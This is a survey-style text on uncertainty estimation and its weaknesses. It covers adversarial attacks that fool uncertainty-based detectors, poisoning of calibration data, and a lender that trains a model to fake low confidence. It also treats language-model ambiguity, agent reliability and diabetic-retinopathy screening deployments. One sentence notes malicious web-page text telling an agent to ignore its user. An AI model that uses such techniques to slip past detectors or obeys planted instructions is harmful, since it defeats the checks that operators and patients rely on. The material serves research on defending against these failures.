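The best-known attacks alter an image to change the network's answer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes the failure of an early defence that used high uncertainty to detect such images. The 2017 detector used the variance from Monte Carlo dropout and caught 96% of altered CIFAR-10 images, with false alarms on 1% of normal ones. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also lowered the variance. It got past the detector 98% of the time, although it needed notably large changes to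 the images.

Other attacks change only the stated uncertainty. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would notice nothing. For one ImageNet classifier, accuracy stayed at 76.01% while AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, rose from 0.070 to 0.457. Ranking answers at random would give about 0.24, so refusing the least confident answers would have raised the error rate among the rest. The attack did not use the classifier's parameters, but it used ten other networks of the same design. Against four other designs, it raised AURC to between 0.30 and 0.36, still worse than random.

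The attack also defeated SelectiveNet, a network trained to refuse doubtful cases. One version answered 78% of CIFAR-10 images and got 0.67% of those answers wrong. Under attack, its error rate at the same answer rate was 8.29%, higher than the 6.46% it would have had if it had answered every image. Almost none of its refusals prevented an error, since refusing only images it classified correctly would have given an error rate of 8.30%.

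This attack requires the right answers, or another accurate model to supply them. Some of the changes were also too small to work outside a computer. With full knowledge of the ImageNet classifier, Galil and El-Yaniv raised its AURC to 0.269 by changing pixel values by about a tenth of one brightness level on a 256-level scale. Saving the picture in an ordinary format would probably erase such a change. The attack that raised AURC to 0.457 used changes of about five levels, which are more likely to survive.

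Ledda and colleagues altered images to lower the model's uncertainty, whether or not its answer was right. They mixed 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10 with 900 foreign ones from CIFAR-100 and altered the foreign ones. As the alterations grew larger, the uncertainty methods eventually began to reject familiar images before foreign ones.

In tests by Ledda and colleagues, deep ensembles were the least robust method and dropout tended to be the most robust. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted their attack better than a single network, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones. Both results can be true because Ledda and colleagues mainly compared ensembles with dropout and measured how far the uncertainty fell, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence still ranked correct predictions above errors.

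An attacker can also raise the uncertainty, so that hospital staff have to review cases the system could have handled. Ledda and colleagues describe this attack but do not test it. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that enlarges conformal prediction sets until they are no longer informative.

### Getting past an input check

OOD detectors have the same weakness. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), two detectors that worked well on unaltered foreign images accepted a high percentage of altered ones. Both relied on low confidence to recognize foreign images, and the attack raised it. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.1 to 0 under attack. Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, raised the score under attack to 70.2 but lowered the score on unaltered images to 87.4.

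The benchmark results described earlier do not show which detectors would resist an attack. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that OpenOOD tests natural shifts and corruptions rather than attacks.

A test with attacked images can mislead if the attack ignores the detector. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: energy, how easily the prediction could change, and whether it stays stable when the image is flipped or cropped. An attack that leaves one signal normal might disturb another. Against attacks aimed only at the classifier, the combination had a higher average AUROC than all 15 comparison methods on each of four networks. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that these attacks were not adapted to the detector, so the result does not show whether the advantage would hold against an attacker who tried to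 keep all three signals normal.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) explains that a detector can appear effective against fixed attacks but fail once an attack also targets its score, and that detecting attacks can be as hard as classifying the attacked images correctly. It also warns that an attack may fail because the defence disrupts the attacker's calculations, even though harmful inputs still exist. *GPromptShield* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about networks that process graphs, such as links between people. Many defences are less robust than their original evaluations reported because they look for a property that attacks usually disturb, and an attacker can defeat them by preserving it.

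An attack adapted to a defence does not always defeat it completely. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector of unusual images that had an AUROC of 0.977 on unaltered images. A standard attack reduced this to 0.762, and one adapted to the defence reduced it to 0.671. On another dataset, the adapted attack reduced the AUROC to 0.554, only slightly better than chance.

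### Tampering with the calibration data

An attacker who can edit a clinic's records may not need to alter any new inputs. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the width of the conformal intervals depended on the 95th smallest of 99 calibration errors. If the attacker replaces the five largest errors with tiny ones, the error that was 90th smallest becomes the 95th, and average coverage falls from 95% to 90%. If the attacker instead makes any five errors enormous, the intervals become too wide to use.

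*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) restores the guarantee by assuming that an attacker altered up to k cases in the most harmful way. If altered cases can have any error, guarding against four in the example means using the largest of the 99 errors, and no finite interval guards against five. The paper assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each case, which can make the correction smaller.

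In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) divide the calibration data into parts and calculate a separate prediction set from each. With ten parts and a target of 95%, the final set includes a class only if at least eight of the ten sets contain it. Adding, deleting or relabelling one record affects only one part, so it cannot remove a class that appears in nine sets or add one that appears in six. They protect the training data in a similar way, by training a separate classifier on each part of it.

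Dividing the data into parts requires more labelled cases. At 95% coverage, each part needs at least 19 cases to rule out any answers, so ten parts need at least 190. The protection also weakens as the attacker alters more records.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that limits the harm an attacker can do with any change up to a fixed size, called the radius. Within that radius, it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Ordinary conformal prediction has no such protection. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes can drastically reduce its coverage, because altered inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

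A common remedy, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), is to replace each score with the worst value it could have within the radius. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a cheaper method that adds random noise to each image once before classifying it. The noisy versions of two similar images overlap heavily, so a small change to the original cannot greatly affect the chance that the prediction set contains the true class. If that chance is β and the noise has standard deviation σ, then after any change of size r it is at least

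Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an attack could reduce coverage from 90% to 78% at worst. To guarantee 90% under attack, the developer has to calibrate for Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) = 96.3% on unaltered images, which requires larger sets. The table shows this trade-off for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column gives the change in brightness levels if every value changes by the same amount.

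| Radius | Change to every value (levels) | Coverage needed without attack | Average classes in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.3 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 99.7% | 10 |

At a radius of 0.50, the average set contains more than half of the classes. At 0.75 it contains all ten, probably because there were too few calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used about 205, but calibrating for 99.7% coverage requires at least 369 before a set can exclude any class.

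All these radii are small compared with the changes an attacker could make to a real object. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, so a sticker on a road sign would exceed every radius in the table. The guarantee also requires noise the attacker cannot predict, because an attacker who knew it in advance could break the coverage.

Certificates can also make predictions less precise in other tasks. Zargarbashi and colleagues marked the parts of street scenes that might contain pedestrians, aiming to miss no more than 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians covered 1.6% of the image. The marked area covered 18.9% without protection and 25.2% with protection at a radius of 0.06.

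*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids random noise by limiting how much the network can stretch distances, as spectral normalization does in SNGP. If the score can change by at most L times the change in the input, an attack of size r can move it by at most L·r. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.02 and a 90% target, the method's prediction sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average, which is still too many for most purposes. An older method that uses random noise returned all 1,000.

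A developer could instead keep the smaller, ordinary sets and calculate how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues found a mathematical mistake in two earlier guarantees of this kind, one from Gendler and colleagues in 2022 and the other from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. They compare the mistake to overfitting and avoid it by estimating the loss of coverage on labelled cases not used for calibration. Their corrected bounds hold for every radius at once, with a chosen probability.

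### An operator who feigns uncertainty

The attacker may also be the organization that runs the system. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for these applicants, then sends them through a long review that discourages them from continuing, so regulators would see few outright rejections.

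Rabanser and colleagues demonstrated this on credit data. They targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the dataset. The training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 60% but kept the correct answer more probable. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before and 91.8% after, and accuracy within the group stayed close to 94%, so an audit of accuracy would not reveal the change.

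Calibration reveals the manipulation, because a model that is right 94% of the time should not report 60% confidence. The average calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In the proposed check, an auditor supplies labelled reference cases and measures calibration in each range of confidence. The lender then proves the result with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that keeps the model hidden. This prevents the lender from inventing confidence values for the audit.

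The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model and 333 seconds for a larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces. Checking 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the credit model and almost four days for the face model.

The check can find manipulation only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. Even then, other cases may partly hide the problem. In the credit data, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the targeted range was 11 percentage points, although the group alone should show a gap of about 34, probably because the range also contained applicants about whom the model was genuinely unsure. An auditor who suspected discrimination against a group could measure calibration for that group separately.

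Models trained in good faith can also be badly calibrated, so poor calibration does not prove intent, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend further investigation when a model fails the check. A well-calibrated model can still be unfair. A lender could leave a group out of the training data so that the model's uncertainty about its members was real. If the model's confidence matched its lower accuracy for that group, the lender would pass the check and could still refuse them.

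## Does the separation work for language models?

The lender's model only had to predict whether an applicant would repay. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that also takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a flight booking. Nobody can list all the possible outputs of either in advance, and several may be right.

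For a language model, prediction reliability is the chance that a particular answer or action is right. Input-data risk arises when a prompt is ambiguous, leaves out information, relies on outdated facts or sets an unfamiliar task. It also arises when the prompt contains malicious text, such as instructions on a web page for an agent to ignore its user.

Ambiguous questions are common. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work that found ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give examples such as "Who was the president?", which leaves out the year, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which leaves out the country.

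### What counts as an unfamiliar prompt?

A road-sign network has a list of classes, so a sign that is not on the list is clearly new. A language model has no such list. Its training data cover much of the web and touch on nearly every subject, so almost no prompt is out-of-distribution if prompts are judged by subject. But most long prompts are sequences of words that never occurred in the training data, so they are out-of-distribution if judged by exact wording.

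Neither definition identifies the prompts that cause errors. "Who is the prime minister?" is a familiar question, but after an election the model's answer may be wrong, which is an example of concept shift. A check on the prompt could show that the answer changes over time, but not whether it has changed.

Distance from the training data is also hard to measure because outsiders rarely have those data. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that this is true even of models described as open, so researchers have to use substitute texts. They tested the effect of substitution on a small network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. When they estimated its uncertainty using posts from one subject area, such as computing, the estimate was too low for that area relative to the others. The choice of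 substitute therefore partly determines which inputs look familiar.

The paper's own method avoids the problem by assuming that all the model's parameters are equally uncertain. When used to detect wrong answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.63 on questions with conflicting plausible answers but was close to chance on trivia questions.

### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest score is token probability. The model gives each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.60 and one of 40 tokens has 0.13, even if both make the same claim. Averaging over the tokens reduces the effect of length. But the model still divides probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", although they mean the same thing.

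Semantic entropy removes differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to find arbitrary false answers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can check.
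3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It gives "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping by meaning leaves eight answers for Canberra and two for Sydney, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

To get a stated confidence, the system shows the model its own answer and then asks for the probability that the answer is correct. A probe, the fourth method, is a small model trained to predict errors or uncertainty from the language model's internal activity. It can work before the language model has written any text, but it needs labelled questions and access to the language model's internals.

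The best uncertainty score depends on the task. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two scores on GPT-3.5, an older model. Stated confidence was better at finding wrong answers to factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.64 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy was better, with 0.88 against 0.58 for stated confidence.

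Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers were "Sydney", the entropy would be 0. *Uncovering Confident Failures* addresses this by also measuring disagreement among several language models of similar size. This helps only if the models don't all make the same mistake.

### Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge

None of these scores shows whether the problem lies in the question or in the model. Hou and colleagues try to find out by clarifying the question. Their method writes several readings of it, has the same model answer each one several times, and then divides the entropy of all the answers:

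H(Y) = I(Y; C) + Σ_c q(c) H(Y | c),

where Y is the answer, C is the reading and q(c) is the weight of reading c. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures disagreement between readings. The last term is the average disagreement within a reading.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose a model answers the question ten times for each film and sometimes names Idris Elba, who voiced the tiger.

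| Reading | Holloway | Johansson | Elba | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 film | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 film | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Both, equally weighted | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.36 |

The average entropy within a reading is 0.36 bits, so the disagreement between readings is 1.36 − 0.36 = 1 bit. If the user named the film, that bit would disappear, leaving the 0.36 bits that come from the model's poor knowledge of the 2016 cast.

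The formula has the same form as the entropy decomposition for ensembles, but the roles are reversed. Here the network stays the same and the question changes, so disagreement between readings of the question counts as aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty as it did between networks in an ensemble.

Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement between readings could identify ambiguous questions. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a standard collection, disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.72 with readings written by GPT-4 and 0.90 with readings written by people, while semantic entropy reached 0.55. The quality of GPT-4's readings therefore limits the method much more than the formula does. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) also uses clarification, but it relies on a helper model more advanced than the one under test, and a developer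 may not have such a model.

Tang and colleagues argue that the relevant readings of a question differ from model to model. A model that has learned about only one of the films cannot offer the other as an alternative. Their method asks a model for all plausible answers and has it write a clarified question for each. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably repeats it when asked the clarified question. The system abstains if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks the user which reading they meant if several remain.

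The method recovered the set of valid answers best in 7 of 12 model-dataset pairs, which included models up to GPT-5.5. Its advantage was smaller for larger models, which could often list the alternatives when asked once. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the reference answers also had to pass a test in which the model answered a clarified question.

The rule for deciding when to ask a clarifying question also leaves out the user's risk. A model that can answer only for the 2016 film would reply "Scarlett Johansson" without asking, even if the user meant the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues treat this as correct behaviour because the model has no other answer. But the question is still ambiguous, and the user gets no warning.

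### When several answers are right

Clarification cannot help with a request such as "Name one princess in *Frozen*", since both Elsa and Anna are right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on such questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025). They used the number of times Wikipedia mentions each fact to estimate how common each valid answer should be. For *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, so the target was 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the model's own distribution of answers.

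The table shows how well three scores ranked questions by this quantity. The results for disagreement cover two groups of three models, and those for the other two scores cover six models. The numbers can be read like an AUROC. TriviaQA questions have one right answer, while many questions in the other two datasets have several.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
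| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues also explain the collapse mathematically. If only one answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so entropy is a useful warning. When several answers are right, entropy no longer tracks epistemic uncertainty in this way. Suppose a model gives one answer 67% and another 33%, so the entropy is 0.91 bits. For the *Frozen* question, this distribution is exactly right and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only the less likely answer were right, the epistemic uncertainty would be 1.6 bits. No formula that uses only the model's output distribution can distinguish the two cases.

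However, their target differs from prediction reliability. A model that always answered "Elsa" would be right every time but would have high epistemic uncertainty by this definition, because it never mentions Anna. An estimator could therefore fall to near chance at estimating the distance from the Wikipedia frequencies without getting equally worse at finding wrong answers.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests reliability more directly by accepting any valid answer as correct. It uses 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with too little information to answer. For the last version, only a request for clarification counts as correct. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score rejects wrong answers no better than chance and 1 if it rejects every wrong answer before any right one.

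| Model and score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Semantic entropy did not get worse for the small Llama model when a question had several right answers, possibly because a small model has learned only one of them and repeats it. A larger model may spread its probability over all of them. If it gives eight valid answers equally often, the entropy is 3 bits even though it never makes a mistake.

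Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models usually gave consistent answers based on one interpretation, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A single uncertainty threshold would therefore reject good answers to questions with several right answers and accept answers based on a guess about what an ambiguous question meant. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same loss of performance in a limited test.

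Giving an error detector information about whether a question is ambiguous can help it predict errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this helped for every model and uncertainty score it tested. But the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which may not exist for a new field.

### When the system can ask a question

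Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unsuitable for interactive agents, because a chatbot can ask for more information, while a classifier has to work with the image it receives. For example, a user might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. If the chatbot has to answer immediately, the uncertainty is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. If it can ask for the country, the same uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know which country matters, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again.

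The task itself may also be unclear. A user who pastes in a letter may want a summary, a translation or a reply. Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating such gaps as a separate source of uncertainty, "underspecification", and studying which questions an agent should ask. They also want agents to describe the remaining possibilities in words. They accept that the old terms are useful for choosing training data, and that a number is better when another program must act on the uncertainty.

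Their argument is stronger against fixed labels than against the measurements. In the Jungle Book example, asking which film the user meant would remove 1 bit of uncertainty on average, however that uncertainty is labelled. An agent could use this number to decide whether to ask. It would also have to consider the inconvenience to the user and the harm of a wrong answer, which entropy doesn't measure.

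Language models may not request clarification even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly labeled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also labeled clear questions as ambiguous. When simply given an ambiguous question, even the models that requested clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant documents raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made requests for clarification even rarer.

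Instructions can make this problem worse. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1 did not ask for clarification on any of the 539 ambiguous questions, but the prompt had told it to provide only the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often it would ask in an ordinary conversation.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, and how often it succeeds depends on both its accuracy per step and whether its errors cluster. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 8%. An agent that misunderstands 1% of its tasks and gets every step of them wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others, also gets 99% of steps right, yet it completes 99% of tasks.

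An agent can notice and correct a mistake, but an uncorrected mistake becomes part of the input to later steps. For example, an agent handling airline bookings may open the wrong customer's booking, follow every rule correctly afterward, and still cancel the wrong flight. Its last decision is sound given the record it opened, so a score for that step alone could show high confidence. The input risk at one step depends partly on how unreliable the earlier steps were, which makes the two measures harder to separate than in an image classifier.

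*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research still concerns single questions and answers. The obstacles it lists to studying agents include a lack of detailed benchmarks and the difficulty of modelling how uncertainty changes during an interaction.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on whole tasks instead of individual steps. It covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The study defines twelve measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well confidence predicts success, and safety.

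To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times. If p_t is the share of successful runs on task t and there are T tasks, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)².

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. All the models had low or modest outcome consistency, even though the researchers turned off random sampling where they could. The agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

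Most agents coped well when the researchers made some tools fail, which suggests that agents can recover from obvious errors. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This form of input risk is hard to detect because neither version of the instructions is defective.

The researchers also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was of success. Recent models, especially the Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. The AUROC for separating successes from failures generally improved too on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Better calibration may partly reflect greater accuracy, since an agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises towards 90%, without getting any better at identifying its failures.

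Errors in the benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. Earlier work had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers, so an agent could solve a task, report high confidence and still be marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, measured calibration improved markedly. But only 26 tasks remained, and running each five times provides less evidence than running 130 different tasks.

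## What have deployments shown, and what may a safety case claim?

A benchmark can measure how often a system refuses to answer, but not what happens to the people whose cases it refuses. Some of the best field evidence on those outcomes comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. A nurse or technician photographs the patient's eyes, and a network determines whether the patient needs to see an eye doctor. A quality gate rejects photographs that look too poor to judge.

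### A quality gate in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google screening system. MIT Technology Review covered the study in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist elsewhere to read their eye pictures. The system could give a result in under ten minutes.

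But the gate rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the network was trained on high-quality scans. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking pictures, and they believed some of the rejected images showed no disease.

The system cannot misdiagnose a picture it refuses, so the gate worked as its designers intended. But patients faced delays, travel and missed work, which an error rate for accepted pictures does not measure. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that, to address this, eye specialists began reviewing refused images alongside patients' medical records, which replaced automatic referrals.

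*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and the two raised false alarms about equally often. It referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients. That figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many were due to the gate.

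### Strict and lenient gates in India

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives separate figures for the gate. The study randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites where a Google system had been in routine use. The gate rejected 20.9% of the images, but human graders considered only 13.1% ungradable. At least 351 patients therefore had an image that the gate rejected but human graders could grade.

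The gate rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open fully. The developers had chosen a strict threshold to give the diagnostic network better images.

Strictness also had a benefit. The system referred all 146 patients in the sample who had severe disease. It underestimated the disease in four of them but still rated it serious enough for a referral. The published sensitivity of 97.0% implies that the system graded only about 133 of the 146, so the gate probably sent the other 13 or so to a doctor by refusing their pictures.

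A different system in Punjab had the opposite fault: it accepted too many poor images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 686 eyes at a community health centre. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the system refused only four. A low refusal rate can therefore mean either that the images are good or that the system misses most of the bad ones.

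The Punjab study also showed that a referral did not guarantee an examination. The researchers reached 28 of the 64 referred patients by telephone, and only nine of them had gone for a check. Five of those nine had chosen facilities with no eye care. Eleven patients gave the harvest as their reason for not going. Nobody knows what the other 36 patients did.

Many published results leave out this part of the process. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), missing images also prevented analysis for 5.7% of patients with one product and 7.8% with another, which required two pictures of each eye.

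### Monitoring after release

About once a quarter, the Indian programme monitors its system by drawing some 400 new images at random from all users and having three ophthalmologists grade each one. This can detect any kind of change, including concept shift, but severe disease is rare. The 146 severe cases accumulated over about 18 quarters, or about eight per quarter. If the system began to miss 10% of severe cases, a quarter's sample would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no miss.

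Tests that need no labels can use every image. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared several such tests on 130,486 retinal images, simulating each shift by choosing which images to include. The best test trained a second network to tell old images from new ones. If that network does better than chance on images held out from its training, the two groups differ.

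| Simulated change | Images used to train the test | Images used to test | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality worse than any in the old data | 100 | about 50 | 100% |
| Only patients with other eye or health conditions | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Different mix of acceptable image quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Different mix of men and women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

The numbers are per group, so a clinic that photographs 100 patients a week would need ten weeks to collect 1,000 new images and almost six years to collect 30,500. Only the first change involves images unlike any in the old data, so checking images one at a time would miss the other changes.

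After an alarm, the clinic would still have to find out whether the change mattered. Koch and colleagues' diagnostic network found 82% of the cases needing referral among patients with other conditions, but 58% among patients without them. A shift towards the first group would set off the alarm, even though the network would find a larger share of the cases needing referral. Its overall accuracy would fall slightly, from 94% to 90%, because it would also flag more patients who didn't need referral.

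Labels can also arrive too late to be useful. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) explains that ordinary control charts, which set off an alarm when a statistic leaves its normal range, suit tasks where the correct label is known soon after the prediction. For a tool in use at clinical centres, it compares the distribution of recent results with a known reference. Like any monitoring without labels, this can miss a change in which label is correct for a given kind of image.

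*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) points out that hospitals in the United States have no way to record this kind of shift in the inputs in MAUDE, the federal database of medical device incidents, because it is not an "adverse event".

Published field results are scarcer outside medicine. The British road tests of speed assistance gave no separate score for input risk or reliability. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the institute applied its uncertainty wrapper to an existing component at IAV, an automotive engineering company, but gives no error or refusal rates.

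### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the approach works only if the system operates in conditions similar to those its designers considered. A safety case for eye screening would need to support at least four claims.

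| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gate stops unsuitable pictures | Share caught, for each known kind of defect |
| The system is rarely wrong when it answers | Errors on labelled cases, together with the answer rate |
| Refused patients still get a diagnosis | Waiting times and attendance |
| Conditions have not changed | Shift tests and newly labelled cases |

The first and fourth claims involve input risk, and the second involves prediction reliability. The third is easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 patients have severe disease, the gate refuses 200 of their pictures, and the network misses 1% of the other 800. The network then gives eight patients a false all-clear. If two thirds of the refused patients never attend their appointment, about the same share as among the patients Duggal and colleagues reached, another 133 remain undiagnosed. Halving the network's error rate would help four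 people, but having a specialist read the refused pictures could help far more.

The second claim doesn't require calibrated confidence. If developers fix the refusal threshold in advance and count errors among the accepted cases, they test the whole rule directly, whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities. Calibration matters when a doctor or another program uses the score itself.

Companies can pay for outside tests of such numbers. TEF-Health's *Uncertainty Quantification Analysis* is a European service that checks whether a medical model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated and rise for unusual inputs. It offers checks with or without true labels, and lists calibration error among those that don't need them. But calculating calibration error requires true labels, so a safety case should state where the labels came from.

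### How many error-free cases a claim needs

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. The simplest way to support such a claim is to test the system on independent labelled cases and find no errors. As for a leaf of the uncertainty wrapper, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. Ruling out p at 95% confidence therefore requires

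n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no error | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

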